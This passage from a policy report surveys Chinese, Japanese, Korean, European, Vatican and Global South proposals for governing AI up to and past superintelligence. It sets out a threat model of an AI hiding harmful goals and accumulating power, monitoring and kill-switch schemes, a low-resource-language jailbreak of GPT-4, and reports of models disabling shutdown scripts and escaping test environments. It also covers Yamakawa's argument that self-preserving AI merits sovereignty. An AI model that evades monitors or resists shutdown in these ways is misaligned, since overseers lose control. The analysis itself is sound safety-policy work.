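Yang and colleagues propose a schedule for the monitoring scheme. In the first six months, developers would load two public collections of human preferences, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, and draw up initial rules for sensitive fields such as hospitals and financial supervision. Pilots in countries with good digital administration would run until month 18. By month 36, the scheme would spread worldwide through UNESCO's network of experts.

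The targets are for the system to catch at least 90% of ethical conflicts and for at least 95% of its explanations to be clear enough for the committee to understand them and decide. Numerical targets are welcome in a field that has few, but nobody can measure the first without knowing how many conflicts the system missed. Missing one conflict in ten might also be tolerable in a hospital but not in a superintelligence, where even one miss could be too many.

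The timetable covers adopting a monitoring tool and has no stages for AI itself. It gives no estimate of how capable systems will be at month 36, and no plan for what developers should do if superintelligence arrives at month 12. On the six-part test, the report has an end state and part of a safety method but lacks most of the transition.

### Wang's plan: three ways to prevent disaster

Weibing Wang's *A Comprehensive Solution for the Safety and Controllability of Artificial Superintelligence* (2024) is much closer to an engineer's manual. Wang sorts 47 safety measures into 11 categories and rates them by benefit, cost and likely resistance. The plan appeared in December 2024, about a year and a half before Plan A. Wang calls it theoretical because nobody had built AGI or superintelligence to test it on.

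Wang's first premise is that an AI needs three things to destroy humanity: harmful goals, the ability to hide them, and a great deal of power. Wang lists five forms of power: intelligence, and control of information systems, people's minds, money and weapons. An AI could use each form to gain more of the others. For example, it might hack a bank, hire people with the money, and have them give it access to better computers. Wang thinks this could start before superintelligence, with any system that is very good at hacking, persuasion or earning money.

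Each condition has its own remedy. Alignment is meant to prevent harmful goals. If it fails, monitors check the AI's reasoning and actions for hidden harmful goals. If monitoring fails too, strong defences around computers, minds, money and weapons should keep the AI from gaining power. These defences also protect against criminals, who can remove the alignment and monitoring from any model they have downloaded.

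For alignment, Wang rejects giving an AI a single goal that covers everyone's interests. Developers and users would set their own goals, but common rules would take priority over those goals. The rules would forbid an AI to copy itself, change its own program or goals, deceive people, or resist a monitor who wanted to shut it down. Some rules would apply worldwide, while countries and industries would add their own. As a precedent, Wang cites five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing earlier in 2024.

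### Dividing power

Prevention may not be enough, because a superintelligence could also gain power legally by being very good at business. Wang's second premise is that no AI, company or country should get far ahead of the rest. Wang criticises Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for expecting a single system to end up in charge and trying to perfect that system's goals, and would rather prevent anyone from building such a system.

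Developers would therefore run many separate AI systems with different designs, because identical copies fail together. A mistake by one self-driving car causes one accident, but a flaw or a hidden command in the shared software could turn every car on the road into a weapon at once. Wang worries that low accident rates will hide this danger until it happens.

Five separate groups would share control of each system: legislators would write its rules, developers would build it, evaluators would approve it, monitors could shut it down, and users would set its tasks. Another organisation would operate the system and divide the income. A monitor would earn part of the developer's and evaluator's shares for finding a real fault, and lose money for raising a false alarm. This is a clever way to address a common problem, that paid inspectors often have reasons to overlook faults.

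Wang goes too far in claiming that one honest organisation can stop a bad system even if all the others are corrupt. Evaluators can see what is running, but operators decide what to run, so a dishonest operator could swap the approved system for another. The organisations might also answer to the same government. Wang sees this second problem and wants evaluators from other countries to test each system, and wants AI to help courts, journalists and the public supervise their own government. That is a bold suggestion from a Chinese author, though Wang doesn't apply it specifically to China.

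### When to slow down

Wang argues for slowing down because the benefits of smarter AI stop growing at different levels of intelligence in different fields. A self-driving car that is already perfectly safe, for example, gains nothing from a smarter AI. Customer service reaches this point early, law and translation at about the level of AGI, and education and programming somewhat later. Only medicine and basic science continue to gain much from superintelligence, while the risks keep rising. Wang therefore proposes that governments encourage AI at first, become neutral as AGI approaches, and restrict or stop development near superintelligence until the safeguards are good enough.

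A critic could reply that medicine and basic science are a very large exception. Someone with an incurable disease might accept considerable risk for a cure, and would not think most of the benefits had already arrived. Wang's curve has no units, so it can't measure how much risk a cure is worth. But it shows how someone could consistently favour rapid adoption now and a halt later. That position might appeal to Chinese leaders, who want AI in every factory and have said little about superintelligence.

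For the halt itself, Wang suggests limits on chips, their performance and electricity for data centres. Wang's stranger suggestions include paying AI experts to retire early and banning job advertisements from AI companies. Governments could also ban the use of AI to develop AI, except for safety work. If everyone obeyed, this ban would rule out an intelligence explosion. Wang says that all such limits have to apply worldwide, because countries that adopted them alone would fall behind.

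### The order of steps

Wang's international plan has two series of steps. In the first, friendly countries form regional groups, then the major powers make peace over AI, and finally they bring in everyone else. In the second, countries share safety technology, keep dangerous technology away from criminals and terrorists, accept foreign inspection, and finally agree to limit development. Asia Society expects the US–China talks to follow roughly this order.

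A new international organisation would have five branches, for development strategy, standards, inspection, chips and the sharing of technology. Countries that join its convention could buy advanced chips from other members and inspect their AI projects. In return, they would accept inspection and refuse to supply non-members. Chinese officials would notice the chip incentive, because if both China and the US joined, the US would have to sell China advanced chips "without imposing unreasonable prohibitions".

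Other parts of the design also suit Beijing. International bodies would stay out of ideology and domestic affairs, and the convention must not be an "unequal treaty" that strong countries force on weak ones. In China, that phrase recalls the agreements foreign powers imposed on it in the nineteenth century. However, Wang wrote the plan in English, and its sources are mostly English-language works by writers such as Bostrom and Stuart Russell.

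The weakest part of Wang's plan is the expectation that the major powers will compete until the dangers become obvious and then cooperate. That could happen if AI improves gradually. In an intelligence explosion, the dangers might become obvious too late to set up five new international bodies. Wang also admits that concentrated power gets harder to break up as AI gets stronger, and so wants governments to start early, though this is one of the two measures that face the most resistance.

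Here is how the two proposals do on the six-part test:

| Part of the test | Fudan report | Wang's plan |
|---|---|---|
| End state | A contract that people and superintelligent AI can both revise | Many superhuman systems that check one another under human rules |
| Speed of AI progress | No account | Other people's forecasts, and a method for making new ones |
| Steps in order | 36 months, for the monitoring scheme only | Two ladders of cooperation that depend on rising risk |
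| Safety method | Suspension of conflicts, then a human decision | Alignment, monitoring, security and divided power |
| Actors and compliance | A committee and UNESCO's network, with no enforcement | Five international bodies, and chips only for members |
| Fallback | Renegotiation | Restricting or halting development, but nothing if the major powers refuse |

Wang's plan has something under every heading, which makes it the closest of these Chinese proposals to an end-to-end transition plan. It is more general than Plan A and doesn't describe how a particular government would get from one step to the next, so readers can't easily check whether the steps fit together.

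### Zeng Yi: go slowly, and change together

Zeng Yi, who co-led the World Internet Conference's report on AI safety, is the most prominent Chinese advocate of caution about superintelligence. In October 2025, scientists and public figures launched an open letter calling for its development to be prohibited for now, and the letter had more than 130,000 signatures by February 2026. That month, China Daily published an interview, *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (Jin, 2026), in which Zeng explained why safety should come first. The interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. So Chinese state media will at least print the case against racing to superintelligence, even though it goes well beyond official policy.

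Zeng's research is about what should happen if superintelligence comes anyway. In alignment, people normally set the values and the machine learns them. In a 2025 paper on "super co-alignment", Zeng and his colleagues argued that this won't be enough once the machine is much more capable than people. They propose combining outside supervision, in which people keep the final decision, with an inner kind of alignment. They hope that an AI that understood itself and could imagine what others feel would work out what people need, and care about it, without constant correction. People would adapt as well, and both sides would develop their values together.

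Like Yang's team, which proposed the Fudan contract, Zeng expects human values to change during the transition. But Zeng relies on the machine's character as the safeguard, whereas Yang's team relies on a procedure. One risk of Zeng's approach is that a system can understand feelings without caring about them, as a good swindler does. Researchers would need a way to tell real concern from faked concern, and a superintelligence could probably fake it very well. Also, if an AI helps shape what people want, their later approval is weak evidence that it is well aligned.

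### Xue Lan: rules that can keep up

Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, favours what Chinese policy calls agile governance, because technology changes faster than regulators can write laws and companies know more about their own systems than officials do. Under this approach, officials begin with light rules, stay in close contact with companies, and adjust as they learn. A detailed forty-year plan would make little sense on this view, because its early assumptions would soon be wrong.

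Adaptive rules suit problems that give warning and allow a second attempt, but loss of control might do neither. Xue seems to accept this, since he co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks that Wang cites. He and his co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license the most advanced systems and to halt development if dangerous abilities appeared, which goes further than adjusting rules as the technology changes.

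Xue also thinks that China, as one of the countries building the most capable systems, has to take part in global work on AI safety. He was among the scholars behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which introduced itself to foreign governments in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions, so its influence depends a good deal on the people in it.

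### Zhou Bowen and Zhao Tingyang

Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, believes that AGI is close and wants to use it for science. The lab based its yellow and red lines on his AI-45° Law. Yang and colleagues conclude that this framework works for ordinary AI but fails for general intelligence and beyond, because nobody can reliably quantify the risks of such systems. They may be right about that, but a red line specifies when a developer should stop, and their own report includes no such rule.

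The Fudan team takes part of its vocabulary from Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He calls an event "ontological" if it gives human life a new starting point, as the invention of a technology or an institution sometimes does. He later added that the event must be large enough to change the structure of civilisation. The team applies the concept to AI. It helps explain why some Chinese philosophers find "risk management" too small a term for superintelligence, though it gives governments no guidance on how to respond.

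### The Shanghai Consensus

In July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai for another round of the dialogue that had produced the Beijing red lines. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among the signers of the resulting statement, the Shanghai Consensus. The Shanghai Consensus warns that advanced systems are already showing signs of deception and self-preservation, and could escape human control.

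The signatories asked developers to demonstrate, before release and with outside checks, that their most advanced systems are safe. They asked governments to agree on red lines that other countries could verify, and they wanted more funding for research into AI that is safe by design. These requests would fit easily into Wang's plan or Plan A. The statement doesn't describe an end state or set dates, which probably made it easier for people with different views of superintelligence to sign.

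### Who disagrees with whom

The scholars disagree most sharply about AI's status. Wang would give AI no freedom, no right to reproduce and no legal responsibility, and would let only people change the rules. Yang and colleagues think permanent control is hopeless. They write that a superintelligence put in a cage will soon open the cage or become it, but they admit that it could also reinterpret every line of a contract.

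Each side has identified a weakness in the other's proposal. People and weaker AI systems would have to enforce Wang's rules against an AI more intelligent than they are, while Yang's contract depends on a superintelligence wanting to keep it. Wang's approach is safer in the early years, while people can still switch the systems off. It also allows people to grant machines rights later if they turn out to deserve them, whereas equal votes granted at the start would be much harder to take back.

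Wang also opposes the open release of advanced models, and proposes a members-only platform where each new user needs a guarantor, who loses access if the user leaks anything. China's developers have mostly released their models openly, and the draft export controls of October would let them continue.

### Have any of these ideas influenced policy?

Xue Lan has the best claim to have influenced policy. He chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance, whose 2019 principles included "agile governance", and in 2022 the Party and the State Council adopted the same phrase in their guidelines on the ethics of science and technology. This is influence over how officials regulate, and it doesn't show that they share his views on extreme risks.

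The Fudan team is well connected. According to CGAIG, its advisers include scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Peking University, as well as Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helps write national standards. But the visible influence runs from the government to the team. Yang and colleagues say that new rules on AI ethics reviews, issued by ten government departments in 2026, made their work more urgent. They also judge ethical questions partly by whether they help or hinder innovation, because they want to make China a leading power in science and technology. TC260's safety framework, published two months after their report, kept to the official position that AI must stay under human control and did not take up the idea that machines might vote.

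There is no sign that officials have used Wang's plan. It is harder to tell whether the Shanghai Consensus has had any effect. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda for the November talks with Washington is close to what the scientists who signed the consensus had asked for. Some of them advise the Chinese government, so they may have influenced the agenda. But after a year of incidents involving escaped models, officials could easily have reached the same idea on their own.

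## What have Japan, South Korea and continental Europe proposed?

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, largely shares the view of Yang's team in Shanghai that people can't control a superintelligence for ever, and has built a research programme on it. Governments in Japan, South Korea and continental Europe have mostly written rules and industrial strategies instead. Some of these cover very powerful models, but they don't describe what should happen once AI surpasses people.

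### Yamakawa's programme

Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, asks how people could survive, and live well, in a world that superintelligence dominates. "Singularity" here means the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. The programme has three premises:

1. A superintelligence beyond human control will probably arrive, because the technology keeps improving and stopping it is hard.
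2. Any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and hardware.
3. People should keep as many of their present values as they can while adapting to this.

Yamakawa isn't certain about the first premise. He allows that superintelligence could take more than a century, that people might halt it, or that someone might discover how to control it. In those cases nobody may need his research, which he describes as humanity's last bastion. It is unusual because it is mainly a fallback, the part of the six-part test that most plans handle worst. Plan A's fallback of destroying chips would be little help if a superintelligence had already escaped.

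The research falls into three areas. In the first, researchers would study what a superintelligence is likely to want, for example by simulating societies of AI agents to see which values develop. They would also try to estimate when people would stop being useful to it.

In the second, they would try to influence it while they still could. Yamakawa suggests encouraging altruism, and building an AGI modelled on the human brain to interpret between the two sides. He also suggests looking into electromagnetic-pulse switches that could attack a superintelligence, and bluffing about how many kill switches humanity has. He warns that such methods could destroy trust. Another problem with the bluff is that he proposed it on a public website, which future AI systems will probably have read.

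The third area, "human enhancement", is mostly about society. It covers education, culture, what people would live for without work, and how to spread power so that no single AI rules. Yamakawa's ten draft principles for survival include protecting human rights and passing on human culture "even under the control of AI". These are good aims, but he doesn't explain how people under AI control could insist on them.

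### Rights, and an end state

In a Japanese article of the same year, *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), he also makes a moral argument. If an advanced AI tries to preserve itself and responds to its circumstances with something like pain or discomfort, he thinks people who oppose discrimination should recognise it as a new species with its own dignity and sovereignty. He criticises current alignment research for treating superintelligence as a tool, and prefers "mutual alignment", in which humans and AI adjust to each other. Zeng Yi's co-alignment is similar, but Zeng still wants people to make the final decision.

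*Life revolution scenario* (Yamakawa and Matsuo) describes the most radical version of the end state. Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo, also of the University of Tokyo, argue that people will struggle to control the effects of ever more powerful technologies that spread by exponential replication. They think a society of digital life forms could manage these effects better, and they propose handing over "hegemony" to it so that life can continue indefinitely. But the life that continues need not be human, so a digital society could last indefinitely and still be a disaster for the people who handed power to it.

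Yamakawa's more recent proposals say more about what people would get. In June 2025 he published a one-sentence manifesto calling for people and AI systems to flourish together and protect each other. The following month he gave a talk, summarised in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, in which he listed four things this would need:

- technologies that lead AI systems to develop ethics favourable to people
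- an "immune system" in which AI systems monitor and restrain rogue ones
- a treaty under which people and AI systems defend each other
- decentralised human organisations that AI systems trust

Those organisations would help manage a transition in three stages, from government led by people, through shared government, to government led by AI. Like Plan A, Yamakawa's programme has an end state and an order of steps, but it still falls short of an end-to-end transition plan. Plan A makes its handover depend on alignment, whereas Yamakawa sets no such condition. He also gives no dates and doesn't say who could stop the process if it went badly.

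### Why would a superintelligence cooperate?

Someone at the talk asked what people could offer AI. Yamakawa answered that living societies have become robust over a very long time, and that AI systems could learn from this. But a superintelligence could presumably learn this from books, without keeping any people around.

His better answer, in another paper, is that AI systems depend on people to keep their hardware running. Yamakawa (2024) used the general knowledge of large language models to judge how hard it would be for AI to develop every technology it needs to sustain itself. He concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take over a century at current levels of technology, but much less with human help. The estimate is rough, and AI has advanced a lot since 2024, but it does suggest that people will have some bargaining power at first, though they will lose some of it each time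 they help.

Yamakawa also describes a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025). It holds that advanced AI might arrive at benevolent values by itself under certain conditions. Much of the problem disappears if this is true, but otherwise the shared government in the middle of his transition could be very short-lived.

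The speakers at the 2025 event knew that people who expect an intelligence explosion find symbiosis unrealistic, because one system might overtake everyone before any relationship could form. They hoped for many AI systems with different values, which they compared to the "eight million gods" of Shinto, Japan's traditional religion. They also wanted stronger cyberdefences, so that AI would have less to gain from attacking. Weibing Wang's divided superintelligence and Buterin's defensive acceleration are similar ideas that don't depend on Shinto.

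The cultural explanation is therefore only partly convincing. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who signed the manifesto almost by reflex, attributes this to growing up with *Astro Boy*, a comic about a friendly robot. He thinks Christian cultures find equality with machines harder to accept because they see people as rulers of the world. Yamakawa also accepts that Japanese culture has influenced him, but warns that this could bias him. Japanese institutions run the programme, but it draws a good deal on Anglophone work. Yamakawa published his 2024 proposal in English on LessWrong, an American forum for discussing AI risk, and cited Bostrom and Aschenbrenner.

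Matsubara's other example is shogi, or Japanese chess. Computers now beat every human player, yet the champion Sota Fujii trains with them and the professional game is thriving. But a shogi program has no goals of its own, so the example shows that people can live happily with a superior tool, which is much easier than living with a superior agent.

The philosopher Yasuo Deguchi is more concerned with people's sense of their own worth than with their survival. In lecture slides on the communications ministry's website, *人とAIのあるべき関係* (Deguchi), he calls AI an "Oops-it's-here technology", because it arrived before anyone had worked out how to judge or control it. He fears "human unemployment", in which people lose their jobs and also their standing as the most intelligent beings on Earth. Like Yamakawa, he doesn't expect people to keep that standing. His remedy is to treat people and AI as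 members of a fellowship.

### What the Japanese government has adopted

Very little of this has reached Japanese law. The AI Promotion Act of 2025, available in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), doesn't mention AGI. Its main purpose is to help Japan develop and use AI. It requires companies to cooperate with government policy and citizens to try to take more interest in AI. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give guidance and advice, but the Act contains no penalties.

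The Act also requires a basic plan. The cabinet adopted the first in December 2025. It adopted the second on 14 July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the Japanese drafts of either plan.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts development first. Officials hope AI will help with a shrinking population, too few workers and stagnant wages. They want to concentrate on robots and AI for particular industries, where Japanese firms have long experience and good data. This is similar to China's AI Plus. They also note that AI can now create AI, by which they mean that it writes software, but they don't discuss where that might lead.

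The Japanese draft describes a fairly ordinary economic future. According to a footnote, faster adoption of AI should raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points. The government foresees public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 of 23.1 trillion yen in industry-specific AI, 10.5 trillion in robots and other physical AI, and 68 trillion in the chips that run them. In Plan A, which covers the same years, the economy doubles almost every year.

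On sovereignty, the Cabinet Office wants Japan to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company, especially in government, defence and critical infrastructure. It also wants other countries to rely on Japan. The second aim is plausible, since Japanese firms hold 78% of the world market in photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in making chips. Japan might therefore have more influence over a chip agreement than Plan A allows for.

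The second plan gave more attention to safety. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that officials revised the first plan after only six months, with cyberattacks and models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. They want Japan's AI Safety Institute to test highly capable models for threats to national security, and they intend to revise the plan every year for now. Frequent revision is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it would be too slow if an intelligence explosion began and ended between two revisions.

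The officials also list three current ideas about human responsibility. A person can take part in each task ("human in the loop"), supervise while the AI does the work ("on the loop"), or keep AI as a tool and make the decisions ("in the lead"). All three assume that people can supervise the system, which Yamakawa doubts.

Japan's governing party has gone further than the cabinet. In *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (Liberal Democratic Party, 2026), published in May, the party's AI committee used the term AGI and called for Japan to lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models and how to contain one that became a threat. It also wanted officials to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests under the AI Promotion Act. Two months later, the cabinet promised to keep the law under review and to lead talks on governing "highly capable AI", without mentioning AGI or containment.

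Matsuo, who co-wrote the most radical Japanese scenario, had spoken to the party's committee about national AI strategy in February. He can therefore put his views to people in government, but neither document shows any sign of the scenario.

### South Korea's law for powerful models

South Korea has gone further than Japan in regulating frontier AI. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. An implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the model is. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

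The Act defines generative AI and "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, but it doesn't define AGI. The duties it imposes don't change as models become more capable, so a system slightly above the threshold and a superintelligence would face the same rules. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

When Korean officials talk about AGI, they mostly treat it as something to build. In early 2025 the science ministry proposed an AGI research programme worth about a trillion won. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office that June, wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In August the government picked five teams to develop Korean foundation models, aiming for 95% of the performance of the best foreign ones. For South Korea, sovereignty means having a strong model of its own, which is more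 ambitious than Japan's aim of being able to choose between suppliers.

Lee also spoke about the danger of AI when he chaired a UN Security Council debate on it in September 2025. He borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which might grow up to eat its owner. His government has not published a plan for AI that becomes that dangerous.

### The European Union, France and Germany

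The European Union has the strictest of these laws. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the preamble mentions models that copy themselves or depart from human intentions. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks developers must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and not proceed with a model that exceeds it.

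| | Threshold for special duties | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, with other conditions | Manage risks, respond to incidents, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| European Union | 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

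The Korean fine is trivial for a large American developer, while the European one could run to billions of dollars. But the EU can enforce its rules only on companies that want to sell in Europe. A laboratory in California could build a superintelligence and keep it for its own use, without ever placing it on the European market.

The French government's AI commission took a more relaxed view of extreme risk in its report of March 2024, now mainly of historical interest. Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and the economist Philippe Aghion. They wanted the French to stop demonising AI without idealising it, and mainly feared that France would miss a technological revolution and depend on others. The members included Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about AI takeover, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral. The commission proposed a World AI Organisation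 more than two years before China founded WAICO, but saw it chiefly as a way to set standards and share knowledge.

France has since taken testing more seriously. In January 2025 it set up INESIA, a national institute that links existing public bodies to evaluate AI and its security. But at the Paris AI summit the next month, President Emmanuel Macron put most of his effort into attracting investment. That November, France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on digital sovereignty, which focused mainly on Europe's dependence on American technology.

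In *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, argued on philosophical grounds that AI should extend what people can do and never replace their judgement, because machines don't act for reasons and can't bear responsibility. Yamakawa would object that a machine doesn't need to bear responsibility to take over. The council's argument is about who should make decisions, so it is less useful for predicting who will be able to make them.

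European leaders sometimes talk about very capable AI arriving soon. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050 as officials had once assumed. The Commission's strategies are mostly about data centres, AI adoption and skills, though her forecast seems to call for a plan for the years afterwards.

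### A European laboratory, or a coalition of middle powers

Researchers have suggested more ambitious projects. A network of European AI laboratories, now called CAIRNE, has campaigned since 2018 for a "CERN for AI", a large shared facility named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations developed the idea into a proposal for a well-funded institution that would work on both capability and safety and give Europe its own trustworthy general-purpose models.

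This would combine development, safety and sovereignty in one institution, and might give European governments something to offer in a deal with Washington and Beijing. It might also add a third competitor to the race. The outcome would depend largely on whether the laboratory shared only its safety work or also its most capable models. Like LawAI's proposal for a joint laboratory, this one includes little about what should happen after the laboratory succeeds.

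*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), written at Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposes that countries that can't win the AI race form a coalition, ban superintelligence among themselves, and put growing economic pressure on the superpowers to join. This gives Europe, Japan and South Korea a much larger role than Plan A does. They might have leverage, because the machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML and many of the materials come from Japan. But the coalition would have to hold together against the US, which most of its likely members rely on for their defence.

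Both texts appeared first in English. The Centre for Future Generations wrote for policymakers in Brussels, while the Conjecture plan also comes from an Anglophone institution. The Conjecture plan gives more thought to what middle powers could do than any of their governments has in public, but it is not a Japanese or German plan.

### The Vatican on human control

*Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, mentions both AGI and superintelligence but doesn't try to predict when either will arrive. It argues that human intelligence involves a body, relationships with others and a search for truth, and that AI is a product of this intelligence, not an artificial form of it. On this view, a system could outperform people at every task and still not be the kind of being that should rule them.

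Human control therefore has a moral purpose as well as a practical one. A person must remain responsible for each decision, and no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. The document also says that the "existential risk" some researchers see in AI weapons deserves serious attention. It describes development as good when it serves human dignity and the common good, and raises concerns about a few companies holding too much power. It says little about national sovereignty.

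This position rules out Yamakawa's last stage, an AI-led government, even if that government were kind and competent. The Vatican also warns that looking to AI for what only God can give is idolatry. Its position would probably rule out Plan A's handover too, at least where an AI has the final say over human lives. The Vatican doesn't say how to keep control of a system that can outwit its owners, but it gives a reason not to hand over control voluntarily.

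Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has kept AI near the centre of the Church's teaching. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum* defended workers in the industrial revolution. He said AI was bringing another such revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

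## What have India, Latin America, Africa and the BRICS states proposed?

Like the Vatican, many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America worry about a few companies holding too much power over AI. In their proposals, they mostly ask for a larger share of AI and of the decisions about it. None of the main official texts is a plan for superintelligence. Researchers from these regions have gone further, and one group argues that countries that will never build superintelligence still have strong reasons to worry about it.

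### Harm to countries that don't build the AI

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the argument in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They expected such systems in five to ten years, an estimate that now looks too long.

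They describe six harms. None of them requires a country to have a laboratory of its own:

| Harm | How it could happen | Why poorer countries are more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Companies automate work they used to send abroad | Cheap labour is their main advantage in trade |
| Deadlier wars | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and new bioweapons reach more fighters | Africa, Asia and the Middle East already have the most conflicts |
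| Lasting dictatorship | AI agents watch and censor people, and AI weapons obey orders that soldiers might refuse | Courts, privacy laws and civil society are often weak |
| Manipulation | AI systems that know their users well win their trust | Surveys find more trust in AI, and people have had less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Businesses and governments everywhere adopt models with Western values | Their languages and customs are rare in the training data |
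| Mass death | A misaligned AI resists shutdown and seeks power | They would suffer from a technology that mainly benefits others |

The economic argument is the most detailed. AI would first replace workers in call centres and IT services, where it can already do much of the work, and robots would later replace low-skilled manual workers. Companies would then have little reason to keep factories in poor countries, which would lose the export income that many of them rely on to develop. The paper gives less weight to the possible gains. A clinic with no doctor might benefit more from a good medical AI than a hospital in Boston would. Open-weight models have made such systems cheaper than there was reason to expect in 2024, but a country that has lost its export income will still struggle to pay for them.

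On war, they answer the objection that fighters in poor countries won't be able to get advanced weapons. Foreign powers often supply such weapons. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have faced accusations of sending drones and other arms to the warring sides in Sudan. Smugglers could also supply them, and prices will probably fall, as drone prices did.

The argument about manipulation is weaker. It relies on research linking education to resistance to false information, and on the fact that only 66% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2020. But schooling may offer little protection against a highly capable AI, which might manipulate highly educated people as easily as anyone else.

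Dictatorship and mass death also depend on opposite assumptions, since a dictator needs an AI that obeys and mass death here involves one that doesn't. Abungu and colleagues mention that AI can only serve a dictator if it is controllable. Both dangers could still be real, because nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will be controllable.

### What they ask governments to do

The authors doubt that a government can protect its people by acting alone. People can use virtual private networks to get around a ban on a foreign AI service, as many Chinese internet users do with their country's firewall. A government could try to slow the service down, but the data centres running it are probably abroad. The authors also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society.

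That was slightly too pessimistic. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' posts, and lifted the order the next month only after Meta agreed to changes. But Brazil is one of Meta's largest markets, and Malawi could not have done the same.

Abungu and colleagues therefore want governments to act while companies are still developing the technology. They ask for three things:

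- expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically
- national and regional policies that address its risks
- coalitions that press Western governments and leading companies to consider its effects on poorer countries

These requests are modest, given that the paper ends with human extinction. The third is the most important, but the authors don't say what a coalition would bargain with.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) identifies four ways in which countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect the risk of a global catastrophe. Companies might train dangerous models in data centres there. Developers rely on workers in these countries to rate a model's answers, and use the ratings to train it. Local programmers could modify an open model into a more dangerous one. Finally, these countries have votes and allies in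 international negotiations.

The first two give a government some leverage, because it can attach conditions to a data centre or to the rating work. But few of these countries have large data centres, and AI systems can now do much of the rating. The third is more a danger than a source of leverage, though it makes these governments' cooperation more valuable to everyone else. It has become more pressing since 2023 because Chinese companies have published the weights of much stronger models.

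The fourth is open to every country. Abungu and colleagues give the example of patents on medicines. Developing countries argued that public health should come first, and they largely won in 2001, when the World Trade Organization agreed that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Climate talks are a less encouraging precedent because many of the same countries argued that cutting emissions would slow their growth. Abungu and colleagues raise the possibility that these countries will decide highly capable AI is crucial to their development, in which case they might oppose any limit on it.

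### Whose idea of safety?

Other researchers think the field already pays too much attention to catastrophe. In February 2025, the Brookings Institution in Washington began a series on AI safety and the "Global Majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. In the opening article, *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) writes that discussions of AI safety have focused too much on "speculative existential risks" and too little on harm happening now.

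She also complains that developers like to report how well a model does on the American bar exam, and that several common benchmarks assume knowledge of American law, politics and culture. She suggests adding the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national secondary school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. She claims that Africans do little of the research, contributing less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences.

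The point about tests also applies to catastrophic risks. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages with little training data and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Developers have since improved their safeguards, but a safety test in English still can't show how a model behaves in Zulu.

Many existential risks could fairly be called "speculative" in early 2025, but the word fits less well now that models have disabled their own shutdown scripts and broken out of test environments. Okolo and Abungu also disagree less than their articles suggest. In May 2025 they wrote a piece with Joanna Wiaterek on building African capacity for AI safety, which is listed among the later pieces in Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*.

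### Who pays for this research?

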